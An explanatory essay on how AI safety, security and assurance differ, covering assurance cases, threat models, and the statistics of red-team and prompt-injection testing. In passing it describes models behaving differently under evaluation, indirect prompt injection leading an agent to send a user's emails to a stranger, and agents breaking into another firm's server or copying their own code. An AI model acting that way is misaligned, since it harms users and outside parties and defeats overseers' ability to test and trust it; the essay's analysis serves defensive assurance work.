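# AI safety, security and assurance: how the three properties differ, conflict and can be kept aligned

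## What do safety, security and assurance mean?

An AI system is safe if it does not cause intolerable harm to people or the world around it. It is secure if the system and what it holds withstand deliberate attack and unauthorised use. Assurance is justified confidence, based on argument and evidence, that a claim about the system is true. The claim may concern safety, security or anything else that matters to the people who depend on the system. Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants had already given these terms fairly settled meanings, which AI researchers have partly kept and partly changed.

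*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses an example from computer networking to separate safety from security. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, and the noise may alter it on the way. So she also sends a checksum, a short number derived from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives and compares his result with the checksum. A toy rule is to add up the digits and keep the last digit of the sum. The message 415 then has the checksum 0. If noise turns the message into 475, Bob computes 6 instead of 0 and knows that something went wrong.

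Now suppose that Eve controls the line and wants Bob to read 915. She knows the checksum rule, so she computes the new checksum, 5, and sends it with her forged message, and Bob's check passes. A more complex public rule would not help, because Eve can compute anything Bob can. Alice and Bob need to share a secret key. Alice can then send a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the message and the key. Eve can still change the message, but without the key she cannot produce the correct code for the changed version. The code also catches noise, because a randomly damaged message will almost never match its old code.

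A checksum works well against noise, but an attacker like Eve will study it and look for a way around it.

### Safety and hazards

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the classical definitions, in which safety concerns harm that a system may do to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment may do to the system. The environment is everything outside the system's boundary, including people. Bloomfield and Rushby come from the engineering of critical software, such as flight control, and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Lin and colleagues instead distinguish the two by intent, with accidents under safety and attacks under security, and many AI researchers use "safety" for both. The choice of definition makes no difference in most ordinary cases.

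An accident in San Francisco shows how a system can harm people around it without an attacker. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a self-driving Cruise taxi, which then dragged them several yards. Cruise lost its licence to operate in the city, although Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, think that the company's poor first response probably contributed to that.

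A system can be safe even if it does not prevent every accident. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of an automated emergency brake, which uses machine learning to watch the road and overrides the driver when it predicts a crash. Informally, the brake is safe if its activation prevents accidents in prescribed situations, up to some tolerable quantity. The paper also gives a formal definition. Let S be the set of situations that the engineers know to be safe, and let EB(S) be the set of situations that can result when the brake acts in one of them. The engineers then have to verify that EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking never takes the car out of the safe set. They also have to specify S, but open roads keep producing situations that nobody listed.

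Engineers cannot settle alone how much harm is tolerable. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary standard, defines tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. Those values vary a good deal. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that cutting Germany's road deaths from about 3,200 a year to 320 would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused the 320.

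A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. For the emergency brake, one hazard is braking hard when nothing is in the way. Whether harm follows depends on the surroundings. On an empty road the passengers get a jolt, but on a motorway a lorry close behind may hit the vehicle. ISO/IEC/IEEE ask analysts to record, for each hazard, the harm it can lead to, the events that cause the hazard and the events that lead from the hazard to the harm. The needless braking might be caused by a false radar reflection from a manhole cover, which Rueß and Burton mention as a known way to fool the sensors. It might then lead to a collision because the lorry driver was following too closely.

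When engineers find a hazard, they try to remove it or, if they can't, to reduce its effects. They then have to analyse each remedy for hazards too. For example, if they install a system to put out fires, the failure of that system is also a hazard.

Nobody can therefore establish a component's safety without knowing where it will be used. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. General-purpose AI models fit this scheme badly because their developers sell them as components for applications that other companies will design later. Much of the environment is unknown when the model is released, and so are many of the hazards.

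### Security and threat models

In security, Lin and colleagues distinguish three elements: an asset, which is something of value; an adversary, who intends to steal, damage or misuse it; and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. An AI system's assets include the usual ones, such as customer records and computers, and less usual ones, such as the model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves).

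Security engineers traditionally protect three qualities of an asset:

- Confidentiality: only authorised people can read it. An attacker who copies the model's weights, or coaxes private training data out of its answers, breaks confidentiality.
- Integrity: nobody can alter it without authority. An attacker who slips false examples into the training data, so that a diagnostic model learns to miss a disease, breaks integrity.
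- Availability: it works when its users need it. An attacker who floods a vehicle's communication link until messages no longer get through breaks availability.

Eve's forgery was an attack on integrity. If she had only read the message, she would have broken confidentiality. The authentication code would not have prevented this, so Alice would have had to encrypt the message as well.

Anyone who calls a system secure has to say against whom. A threat model is a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. If a hospital offers its patients a chatbot, the attacker in one threat model might be an outsider who wants other patients' records and can only type into the chat window. In another, the attacker might be an employee who wants to sell a copy of the model and has an administrator's password. The chatbot may well withstand the outsider but have no defence against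 the employee. A security claim therefore depends on its threat model, just as a safety claim depends on a description of the environment. The nuclear industry specifies the worst natural events that a plant must survive, such as the largest credible tsunami, and calls them "design basis events". Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers can set "design basis threats" in the same way.

Public bodies also list safety and security separately. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST is now revising the framework. The list omits assurance, for good reason.

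### Assurance concerns belief

Suppose Alice sends Bob her message with no checksum and no code, and by luck the line is quiet and Eve is asleep. The message arrives intact, but Bob lacks assurance because he has no grounds for believing that the message is intact.

Safety and security are facts about a system and its surroundings, while assurance concerns what we are entitled to believe about those facts. The final draft of an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard, published in December 2025, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", and adds in a note that assurance is always about a claim. Under this definition, it makes no sense to call a system "assured" without stating the claim. A usable claim also specifies the conditions under which it holds, for how long, and how much uncertainty remains.

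A system can therefore be safe without being assured. An AI model might run for ten years without hurting anyone, even though no one had good reason to expect that when it was released.

The obvious way to get such reasons is to test the system, which may be enough for modest claims but not for strong ones. In civil aviation, a failure that would bring an aircraft down must be so rare that nobody expects it in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about one failure in a billion hours. If engineers test a system for n hours, see no failure and know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about one half. (If every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of surviving t more hours is n/(n + t), which is one half when t equals n.) For even a one-half chance of a billion hours without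 failure, they would have to test for about a billion hours, or some 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

Aircraft can be certified because engineers don't rely on test results alone. They also analyse the hazards, review the design and check the code against it. If all this makes them 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them predict about 10n further hours without failure from n failure-free hours of testing. Most of this advantage is lost with AI systems built by machine learning, because their behaviour comes from training on examples and their inner workings are too opaque to review as an engineer reviews a design. Engineers must then rely on testing from outside, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Bloomfield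 and Rushby judge that such methods yield very low confidence by the standard of aircraft. Many uses of AI don't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion hours, but the two standards are many orders of magnitude apart, and somewhat longer testing does not close that gap.

Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to support two separate judgements, one on how safe the system is and one on how confident we can be in that assessment. A change to the system can improve one much more than the other. Suppose a developer has a second team build another model independently and lets the system act only when both models agree. If each model makes a given dangerous mistake once in a thousand cases, and the mistakes are independent, both will make it once in a million. But the cases that are hard for one model may also be hard for the other, so the true rate could be anywhere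 up to one in a thousand. The second model very likely makes the system safer, but it adds much less to anyone's confidence because it is so difficult to show how much safer the system is.

Some writing on AI uses "assurance" differently. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an overview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification, and uses "assurance" to mean that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. NIST's list puts that quality under "explainable and interpretable". It can help to supply evidence, but a system that is easy to understand may still be dangerous. Here, "assurance" always means justified confidence in a claim.

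### The parts of an assurance case

Engineers set out the grounds for their confidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to evidence. If the top claim concerns safety they call it a safety case, and if it concerns security a security case. Real cases can be very large (what goes into one belongs with the work of the design team), but the parts fit into four lines. Suppose that the hospital wants its chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines:

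- Claim: in use at this hospital, the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than one answer in 10,000.
- Argument: the test questions are a random sample of what patients ask, so the error rate in the test is a guide to the error rate in use.
- Evidence: pharmacists checked the chatbot's answers to 30,000 of these questions and found no dangerous dose.
- Defeater: the chatbot may recognise a test and answer more carefully there than it does with patients.

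The numbers are invented but consistent. If the true error rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 clean answers in a row would be 0.9999 to the power of 30,000, or about 5 per cent, and a higher error rate would make it smaller still. So the hospital has a measure of how safe the chatbot is and a measure of how far to trust that result.

All of this holds only if the argument is sound. The pharmacists have established only a fact about 30,000 test answers. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the measured claim and distinguish it from the useful claim, which here is about patients. Inferring the useful claim from the measured claim requires a theory, in this case the theory of random sampling. This step is easy to overlook because the evidence looks so solid.

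A defeater is a reason why a claim in the case might be false or its evidence insufficient. The one above is realistic. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If the hospital's chatbot is such a model, all 30,000 answers could accurately show how it behaves in tests but not how it behaves with patients. More test questions of the same kind would not help. The hospital might instead run a supervised trial in which pharmacists check a sample of the chatbot's replies to real patients before the patients see them.

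In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, the people writing an assurance case look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, because the main dangers in assurance are complacency and confirmation bias. They must either refute each defeater with its own argument or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can keep refuted defeaters in the case so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

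Even a careful safety case can be wrong, since a person who is rightly 95 per cent confident should expect to be mistaken one time in twenty. Rueß and Burton worry that where engineers cannot fully specify what an AI system in open surroundings ought to do, they may also lack confidence that the statements in its safety case reflect the safety it has actually achieved.

### Four combinations

Safety and security are separate properties, so a system can have both, one or neither. The self-driving car and the medical system below come from Lin and colleagues. In the table, "safe" means safe in ordinary use, with no attacker. Engineers disagree about whether a car that a stranger can take over should be called safe.

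| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | An emergency brake that acts only when it should, and that runs only software carrying its maker's cryptographic signature | A self-driving car that copes well with normal traffic, but whose controls a hacker can reach remotely |
| Unsafe | A medical AI that keeps its patient records out of attackers' hands, but whose built-in bias leads to harmful decisions | A chatbot that invents medical advice, and that gives away confidential data when an attacker hides instructions in a text it reads |

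Assurance supplies the grounds for placing a system in one cell of this table rather than another; it does not add a third dimension. Experience alone seldom gives a system's owner those grounds. The car with the exposed controls may run for years exactly like a car without them, because no hacker has yet tried to attack it. To place the emergency brake in the top left cell, its maker needs a safety case that describes its environment and a security case that describes its threat model. If only the safety case exists, the brake may still be secure, but the buyer is taking that on trust. Good evidence can also support an unwelcome claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend counter-cases, which are arguments for the opposite of what the developer hopes to show. A hospital with a strong counter-case against its medical AI knows enough to restrict the system or withdraw it.

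## Where is the line between safety and security disputed?

According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025), experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hacking, data breaches and poisoned training data. They agree much less about AI safety. Some take it to mean that a system works reliably, for example, that a self-driving car stops at red lights. Others extend it to deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards.

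The agreement about security is weaker than it looks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts, lists a common terminology among the field's priorities. It also classes an attack by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks in many steps, for example by browsing the web and running programs) on the computers it runs on as a security problem, even though no outsider threatens the model in that case. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could gain from the recommendations.

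### Rival definitions

Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, while Bloomfield and Rushby use the direction of harm. In their account, safety concerns harm the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. Taken literally, this second rule makes a flood in a data centre a security failure, unless one adds that security concerns deliberate acts.

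*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two fields by what they protect and against what. Safety work typically protects the outside world, mostly against accidents, while security work protects the system against malicious people. The paper offers this as an account of how the fields developed rather than as a strict rule. The distinction leaves out protecting the outside world against malicious people, such as a criminal who uses a model to write malware. Much of the dispute is about who is responsible for that work.

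One way to settle the dispute is to let a single term cover everything. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Lin and colleagues quote it, uses safety as the umbrella term, which includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". It defines security much more narrowly, as resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Thacker (2023), in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, instead makes AI security the umbrella term. Under it he places "alignment", which means preventing AI from killing us, and "safety", which means preventing it from giving bomb-making instructions or making racist remarks. His reasons are that students can't search for a subject, and applicants can't judge a job, if the label means something different to everyone who uses it.

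Qi and colleagues report that the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf makes a three-way distinction between model alignment, system safety and security. An aligned model can still be part of an unsafe system. Suppose the hospital chatbot's developers intended it to quote the standard adult dose of a medicine, and it always does. The model behaves as they intended, but on a children's ward the same answer could kill a patient.

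In *AI Security*, a short blog post from November, Schneier (2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. He does not define these phrases, but they presumably mean protecting AI systems, using AI to protect other things, and protecting people and their computers from AI. If so, "security from AI" includes much of what Bloomfield and Rushby call safety. Schneier mainly wants researchers to know which of the three they are working on.

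### Five test cases

The definitions by intent and by direction of harm are precise enough to test on examples.

| Case | By intent | By direction of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives a patient a wrong medical answer | Clear: safety | Clear: safety |
| A curious user gets past a refusal | Fails: the user means to break the rule but means no harm | Clear if the refusal counts as part of the system: security |
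| A paying user wants malware, and the model writes it | Fails: the user is malicious but does not attack the AI system | Clear: safety |
| A hidden instruction in a web page takes control of an agent | Clear: security | Two verdicts: security when the page takes control, safety when the agent then harms someone |
| An agent attacks an outsider on its own initiative | Fails unless software can have intentions | Depends on the system: safety for the developer, security for the outsider |

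The medical answer is easy to classify as a safety failure, because nobody intended harm and the system harmed a person. Lin and colleagues use almost the same example, in which gaps in the training data cause the error and a user relies on it.

It is harder to classify a case in which someone talks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb but has no plan to use the answer. Qi and colleagues concede that such cases are a grey area, because people sometimes give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. They cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example. Anyone who defines security by intent has to decide whether it is enough that the user acted deliberately, or whether the user must also have meant harm. Under a definition based on the direction of harm, the user's motive doesn't matter, and the case is a security failure because someone outside the system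 made it do what its owner had forbidden. But this assumes that overriding a refusal damages the system, and many people would disagree.

Qi and colleagues argue that if an attacker can break a model's refusal, security has failed whatever happens next, because the refusal is a critical property of the system. In the terms of the previous section, the attacker has violated the integrity of a safeguard. Critics of jailbreak research often point out that the bomb recipes models produce are naive and impractical, so breaking the refusal creates little real danger. Qi and colleagues accept that the harm may be moderate, but they think researchers should study such failures while the consequences are still small, because the same weakness will matter more in a more powerful model.

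This is a good argument about safeguards meant to stop serious harm, but it is weaker for other safeguards. A developer may also train a chatbot to decline rude limericks, and it would be odd to call every rude limerick a security breach. Distinguishing the critical refusals from the others requires a threat model, which ultimately refers to harm. The forecast about more powerful models has held up well. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, a working draft from July, Rescorla (2026) judges that existing models are already useful to attackers and can mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

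One disputed case is a customer who pays for an AI subscription, asks for a program that encrypts other people's files, and gets it without a jailbreak. His malicious intent makes this look like a security problem, but Lin and colleagues' definition of security requires an attack on the AI system's data, algorithms or operations, and he has attacked none of these. Bloomfield and Rushby want safety analysis to cover harm from rogue users as well as from system faults, so for them the case belongs to safety. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, lists misuse under security. If a security team followed Lin and colleagues while a safety team followed NVIDIA, each could conclude that the other was responsible for this customer.

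How a failure is classified may also affect who pays for the damage. Qi and colleagues suggest that, under US law, a company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and users bypassed its safeguards, a court might find that the users' attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues are very tentative about this, and they add that no settled best practice exists.

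In the fourth case, a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to send the user's emails to a stranger, and the agent obeys. Security engineers call this indirect prompt injection. The incident is an attack if we classify it by intent, and a security failure followed by a safety failure if we classify it by direction of harm, because the page first corrupts the agent and the agent then harms its user. Qi and colleagues describe the same causal chain more generally and conclude that safety often requires security. If we instead draw the system's boundary to include the user's mailbox, the whole incident is a security failure.

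Some recent work gives up the two-way division and sorts cases by where the danger comes from. Rescorla separates misbehaviour without any adversary, results that an attacker controls by constructing the input, and direct use of AI by attackers. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, uses three similar threat models:

- A well-meaning user gives an instruction without realising that it is dangerous in the present surroundings. The agent should notice the danger on the user's behalf.
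- A malicious user gives an instruction in order to cause harm. The agent should refuse.
- The user and the instruction are both harmless, but an adversary controls part of what the agent reads and has planted a payload there.

A robot might swing its arm into a bystander under any of these three threat models, so nobody could choose the right remedy from the injury alone. The list of threat models is more useful to a design team than the words "safety" and "security" because each entry implies a different test, but it omits agents that nobody misled.

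### When the agent is the attacker

Suppose a company asks an agent to collect some test results. The agent discovers that they are on another firm's server. Although nobody asked it to, it breaks in and copies them, as agents did to real organisations in 2026.

The adversaries in the paper by Lin and colleagues are all people: hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. No person wanted this break-in, and the paper lists misaligned objectives under safety, so by its definition the break-in is a safety failure. That classification is of little use to the firm that owned the server, which needed the same protection against the agent as against a human attacker. The break-in could count as a security failure if the agent itself were treated as an intentional adversary, but an engineer should not have to settle whether software can have intentions before deciding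 who handles the incident.

The direction-of-harm rule classes the break-in as a safety failure of the agent and a security failure of the server. Both classifications are right because they apply to different systems. The developer has to treat the agent's behaviour as a hazard, and the server's owner has to include the agent in the threat model as an attacker. The rule fails only when the agent attacks the computers it runs on, the case Gekker and colleagues want the field to prepare for. Attacker and target are then parts of one system, so the harm doesn't cross a boundary. The developer can fix the rule by drawing the boundary around the model alone, which makes the computers part of its environment.

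Researchers who classify attacks disagree about whether to include such agents. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) leaves out general failures of model alignment. It includes an agent's concealed misbehaviour only if an adversary induced it, someone implanted it deliberately, or others could exploit it as a security failure. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that taxonomies based on types of attack misclassify a threat that has no outside adversary. It calls this the "agentic insider threat" and compares the agent to an employee who sincerely believes in a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. Such an employee seems loyal, passes audits and does useful work until an unusual situation arises.

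Companies already guard against their own staff, so the comparison is a fair reason for security teams to take an interest. The survey also concludes that no evaluation before release can detect such an agent, but this is true only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly whenever it is evaluated. A real agent might sometimes misbehave during an evaluation, and testers could then detect it.

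Even writers who clearly define safety and security tend to apply their definitions inconsistently. *For Policy’s Sake*, a forum post by a lawyer who works in AI governance, defines safety as protecting humans from AI and security as protecting AI from malicious humans. Yet its examples of security include stopping autonomous agents from copying their own code to other computers, which involves no malicious human.

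### One word for both

English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Under the heading "Security vs safety", the University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Security, Privacy & Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) list a single word each from Welsh, German, French, Arabic and Chinese.

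The boundary between safety and security has caused practical difficulty before. Qi and colleagues write that American officials who considered sharing nuclear techniques with other countries often found safety techniques easier to share, because security techniques could expose weaknesses in American systems. The officials therefore had to define the boundary carefully, particularly in translation, because Chinese and Russian each use one word for both ideas (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*).

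In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, proposes that Chinese engineering reserve *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. *Anbao* already refers to the protection of people and premises, for example in an arrangement between the Chinese embassy in Peru and the Peruvian police. Laws and standards would keep their official titles, and authors would add the new term in their own text.

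Zhao's main argument is that people who review assurance cases may miss security threats to a safety claim if the Chinese documents call both safety and security matters an "*anquan* problem". For example, a self-driving car's safety case might claim that the system has a mitigation for every hazardous scenario the engineers identified. A possible defeater of that claim is a security threat: an attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and install a version that changes a perception threshold, a setting that affects what the car detects. The reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis is complete, and never ask for a threat model, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on the software's suppliers. They would still have a method for handling defeaters, but they would be less likely to raise this one.

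The example is hypothetical, and Zhao documents no review in which this happened. He also grants that Chinese researchers know the difference and can often infer it from context. But he argues that if each reader has to infer the distinction, it will not reliably get into an organisation's records, such as requirement templates, checklists and database fields. The names of research topics lose the distinction too. "Safety-security co-assurance", which means keeping the two kinds of work consistent, becomes the co-assurance of *anquan* and *anquan* in Chinese.

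Conversely, English uses one word, "misuse", where Chinese has two. In Zhao's Chinese table, the sources of safety risk include *wuyong* (using a thing wrongly), and the sources of security risk include people who commit *lanyong* (abusing it). The English version uses "misuse" for both. A rule that makes developers responsible for "foreseeable misuse" could therefore refer to a patient who misreads a dose, a customer who wants malware, or both.

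The strongest objection Zhao expects is that nobody can change established usage. He would start with new papers, textbooks and project documents, and let *anbao* die out if it does not help. To those who think the word does not sound like computing, he replies that "firewall" was once a builder's term.

### Should the two terms be merged?

So many cases involve both properties that one might stop separating them, and *For Policy's Sake* anticipates several arguments for doing so. Engineers often work on safety and security at the same time, and making a car's vision harder to fool serves both. Separate terms can also lead to separate departments that do not talk to each other. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) keeps both terms but treats them as two dimensions of a single risk framework. Axios also warns that overly rigid definitions could backfire.

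Funders have sometimes separated safety research from security research. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that research through a separate programme. A project on how attacks cause accidents does not fit neatly into either category.

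But defining safety broadly enough to include security does not guarantee that security gets attention. Qi and colleagues searched the technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security. A word count is a crude measure, since authors can discuss attacks under the heading of safety. The history of medical devices is better evidence. Manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks under a general framework, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that they considered cybersecurity, and a 2022 law made this a requirement.

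That example also shows a limit of Zhao's proposal, because American regulators had separate words for safety and security. A separate word makes it easier to ask about security, but someone still has to be responsible for asking.

Zhao rejects the objection that safety and security are too intertwined to separate, because causes, symptoms and treatments are intertwined in medicine too, and doctors still need to distinguish them. Joint analysis studies how one property affects the other, so the analyst has to identify each of them first. Zhao reads the engineering slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" as a claim that a security problem may defeat a safety argument, though it can sound like an argument for merging the terms. The slogan would be a tautology if both properties had the same name.

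The hidden instruction in the web page shows why the distinction is useful. A security engineer would ask why the agent could follow instructions in a stranger's text. A safety engineer would ask why the agent could send private emails without checking with their owner, which would have been dangerous even if the agent had merely misunderstood a request. The two questions lead to different fixes, and a team that asked only one would leave the other fault in place.

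## Why does evidence of safety not count as evidence of security?

Safety claims and security claims also need different evidence. In the earlier example, pharmacists checked 30,000 of the hospital chatbot's answers and found no dangerous dose. The hospital can infer a good deal from this about how the chatbot answers patients' ordinary questions, but very little about how it answers people who want it to recommend a dangerous dose, because they will keep looking for a question that works rather than choosing questions at random.

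### Average harm and worst-case harm

Safety engineers usually estimate how often a system fails in expected use. Accidental risks tend to stay fairly stable, as Qi and colleagues point out, so engineers with enough data can estimate most of them reasonably well, though rare surprises remain. Security engineers have to bound the worst an adversary can do. A fault that users trigger by accident once in a million uses hardly changes the accident rate, but an attacker who can trigger it at will can exploit it every time.

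Let L(x) be the harm a system does when given input x. For safety, engineers try to reduce the average of L(x) over the inputs they expect, weighted by how often each occurs. For security, they try to reduce the maximum of L(x) over all the inputs that the attacker in their threat model can produce. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, is one attempt to solve this minimax problem.

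Suppose a model gives a deadly answer to one input in a million, and we score a deadly answer as 1 and any other answer as 0. If all inputs are equally common, the average score is 0.000001 and the maximum is 1. If the developer retrains the model so that half of those inputs no longer get a deadly answer, the average falls by half, but the maximum is still 1. The model is safer than before, but an attacker who finds one of the remaining inputs can do just as much harm.

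The gap between the two measures is probably very wide for language models. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that training a model to suppress harmful output is bound to be imperfect, because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". Suppose a model has 10,000 defects and ordinary users hit each one once in a billion requests. Together the defects cause one failure in 100,000 requests, which may be tolerable for many uses, but an attacker needs to find only one of the 10,000 to cause a failure deliberately.

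Evidence of security could in principle count as evidence of safety, because the average harm over a set of inputs can't exceed the worst harm. If engineers proved that no input in the set causes harm, they would also have proved that its accident rate is zero. But Bloomfield and Rushby report that methods for guaranteeing robustness to small changes in the input have so far worked only on relatively simple systems, not on the object detector of a self-driving car. Even a robust detector could mistake a pedestrian for a signpost and keep making that mistake when the image changed slightly.

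### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), as in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on small medical trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n. For the hospital's 30,000 answers without a failure, the bound is one in 10,000. Drug companies use this "rule of three" to bound the risk of a side effect that never appeared in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

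*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests in which a model receives harmful requests. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 of them. If a model gives no harmful answer to any, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures but weak evidence about rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59 per cent chance of passing all 520.

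These figures assume that the trials are independent, but often they aren't, because test writers produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one of these prompts will probably refuse the others. If each template yields 25 prompts and the correlation between answers to the same template is 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2 per cent.

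A more serious problem is that the trials may not resemble real use. The hospital assumed they did when it treated its test questions as a random sample. Kaur states the problem mathematically, with Q as the distribution of test inputs and P as the distribution of real inputs. A test with no failures limits the failure rate under Q, but not under P unless something links the two distributions, because every failure could lie among inputs that are rare in Q and common in P.

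Kaur also compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that could be used to measure that difference.

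Testers can sometimes correct for a mismatch between test inputs and real ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing, based on an upper bound on the probability that the next input causes a failure the testers have not yet seen. The rule still works under a mismatch if the testers know how the inputs differ. They don't know this when the system faces attackers, who in effect choose the distribution of real inputs after the test has ended and put all its weight on inputs that make the system fail.

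The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, a model from the developer Anthropic, in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 3/129, or about 2.3 per cent. The result is encouraging because these were real attempts to hijack the model, not ordinary requests. But the bound applies only to attacks like those tested, so it doesn't cover new kinds of attack.

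### Repeated attempts

Attackers can also try again. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent. After 3,000 attempts it is about 95 per cent. By the same arithmetic, known as the rule of three, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If attackers can make many more attempts than the testers could, they will probably find something that the testers missed.

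The 0.1 per cent success rate applies only while attackers are searching for an input that works. Once they find one, they can reuse it or sell it. If it works reliably, their success rate rises to nearly 100 per cent. A patient who triggers the same failure by accident has no reason to repeat it.

Published tests of indirect prompt injection provide a check on the assumption of independence. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes success rates for one attempt and for 15. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on an older model. The last column below shows the success rate expected from the one-attempt rate if attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed.

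| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |

Repeated attempts help attackers a great deal, but less than the simple formula predicts, probably because some attacks or scenarios are much easier than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that attacks always succeed in five scenarios out of 100 and never succeed in the other 95. The measured success rate would be 5 per cent after one attempt and still 5 per cent after 100. This would not protect the defender, because an attacker who knew the five weak scenarios would need only one attempt.

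A model's security also depends on where it is used. VentureBeat reports that one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. The coding result is good evidence about the coding environment, but a developer could not use it to show that the model is secure when operating a graphical interface.

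Lowering an attack's success rate still helps, because attempts take time and may attract attention. If a developer blocks an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker with a 0.1 per cent chance per attempt has only about a 1 per cent chance of succeeding before losing the account, though the attacker may open another. Schneier thinks that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The figures above support the second claim, though they can't establish the first. In tests from 2025 and 2026, defences that stopped most attacks still let some through when attackers adapted to them, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 per cent success rate for such attackers as a meaningful risk.

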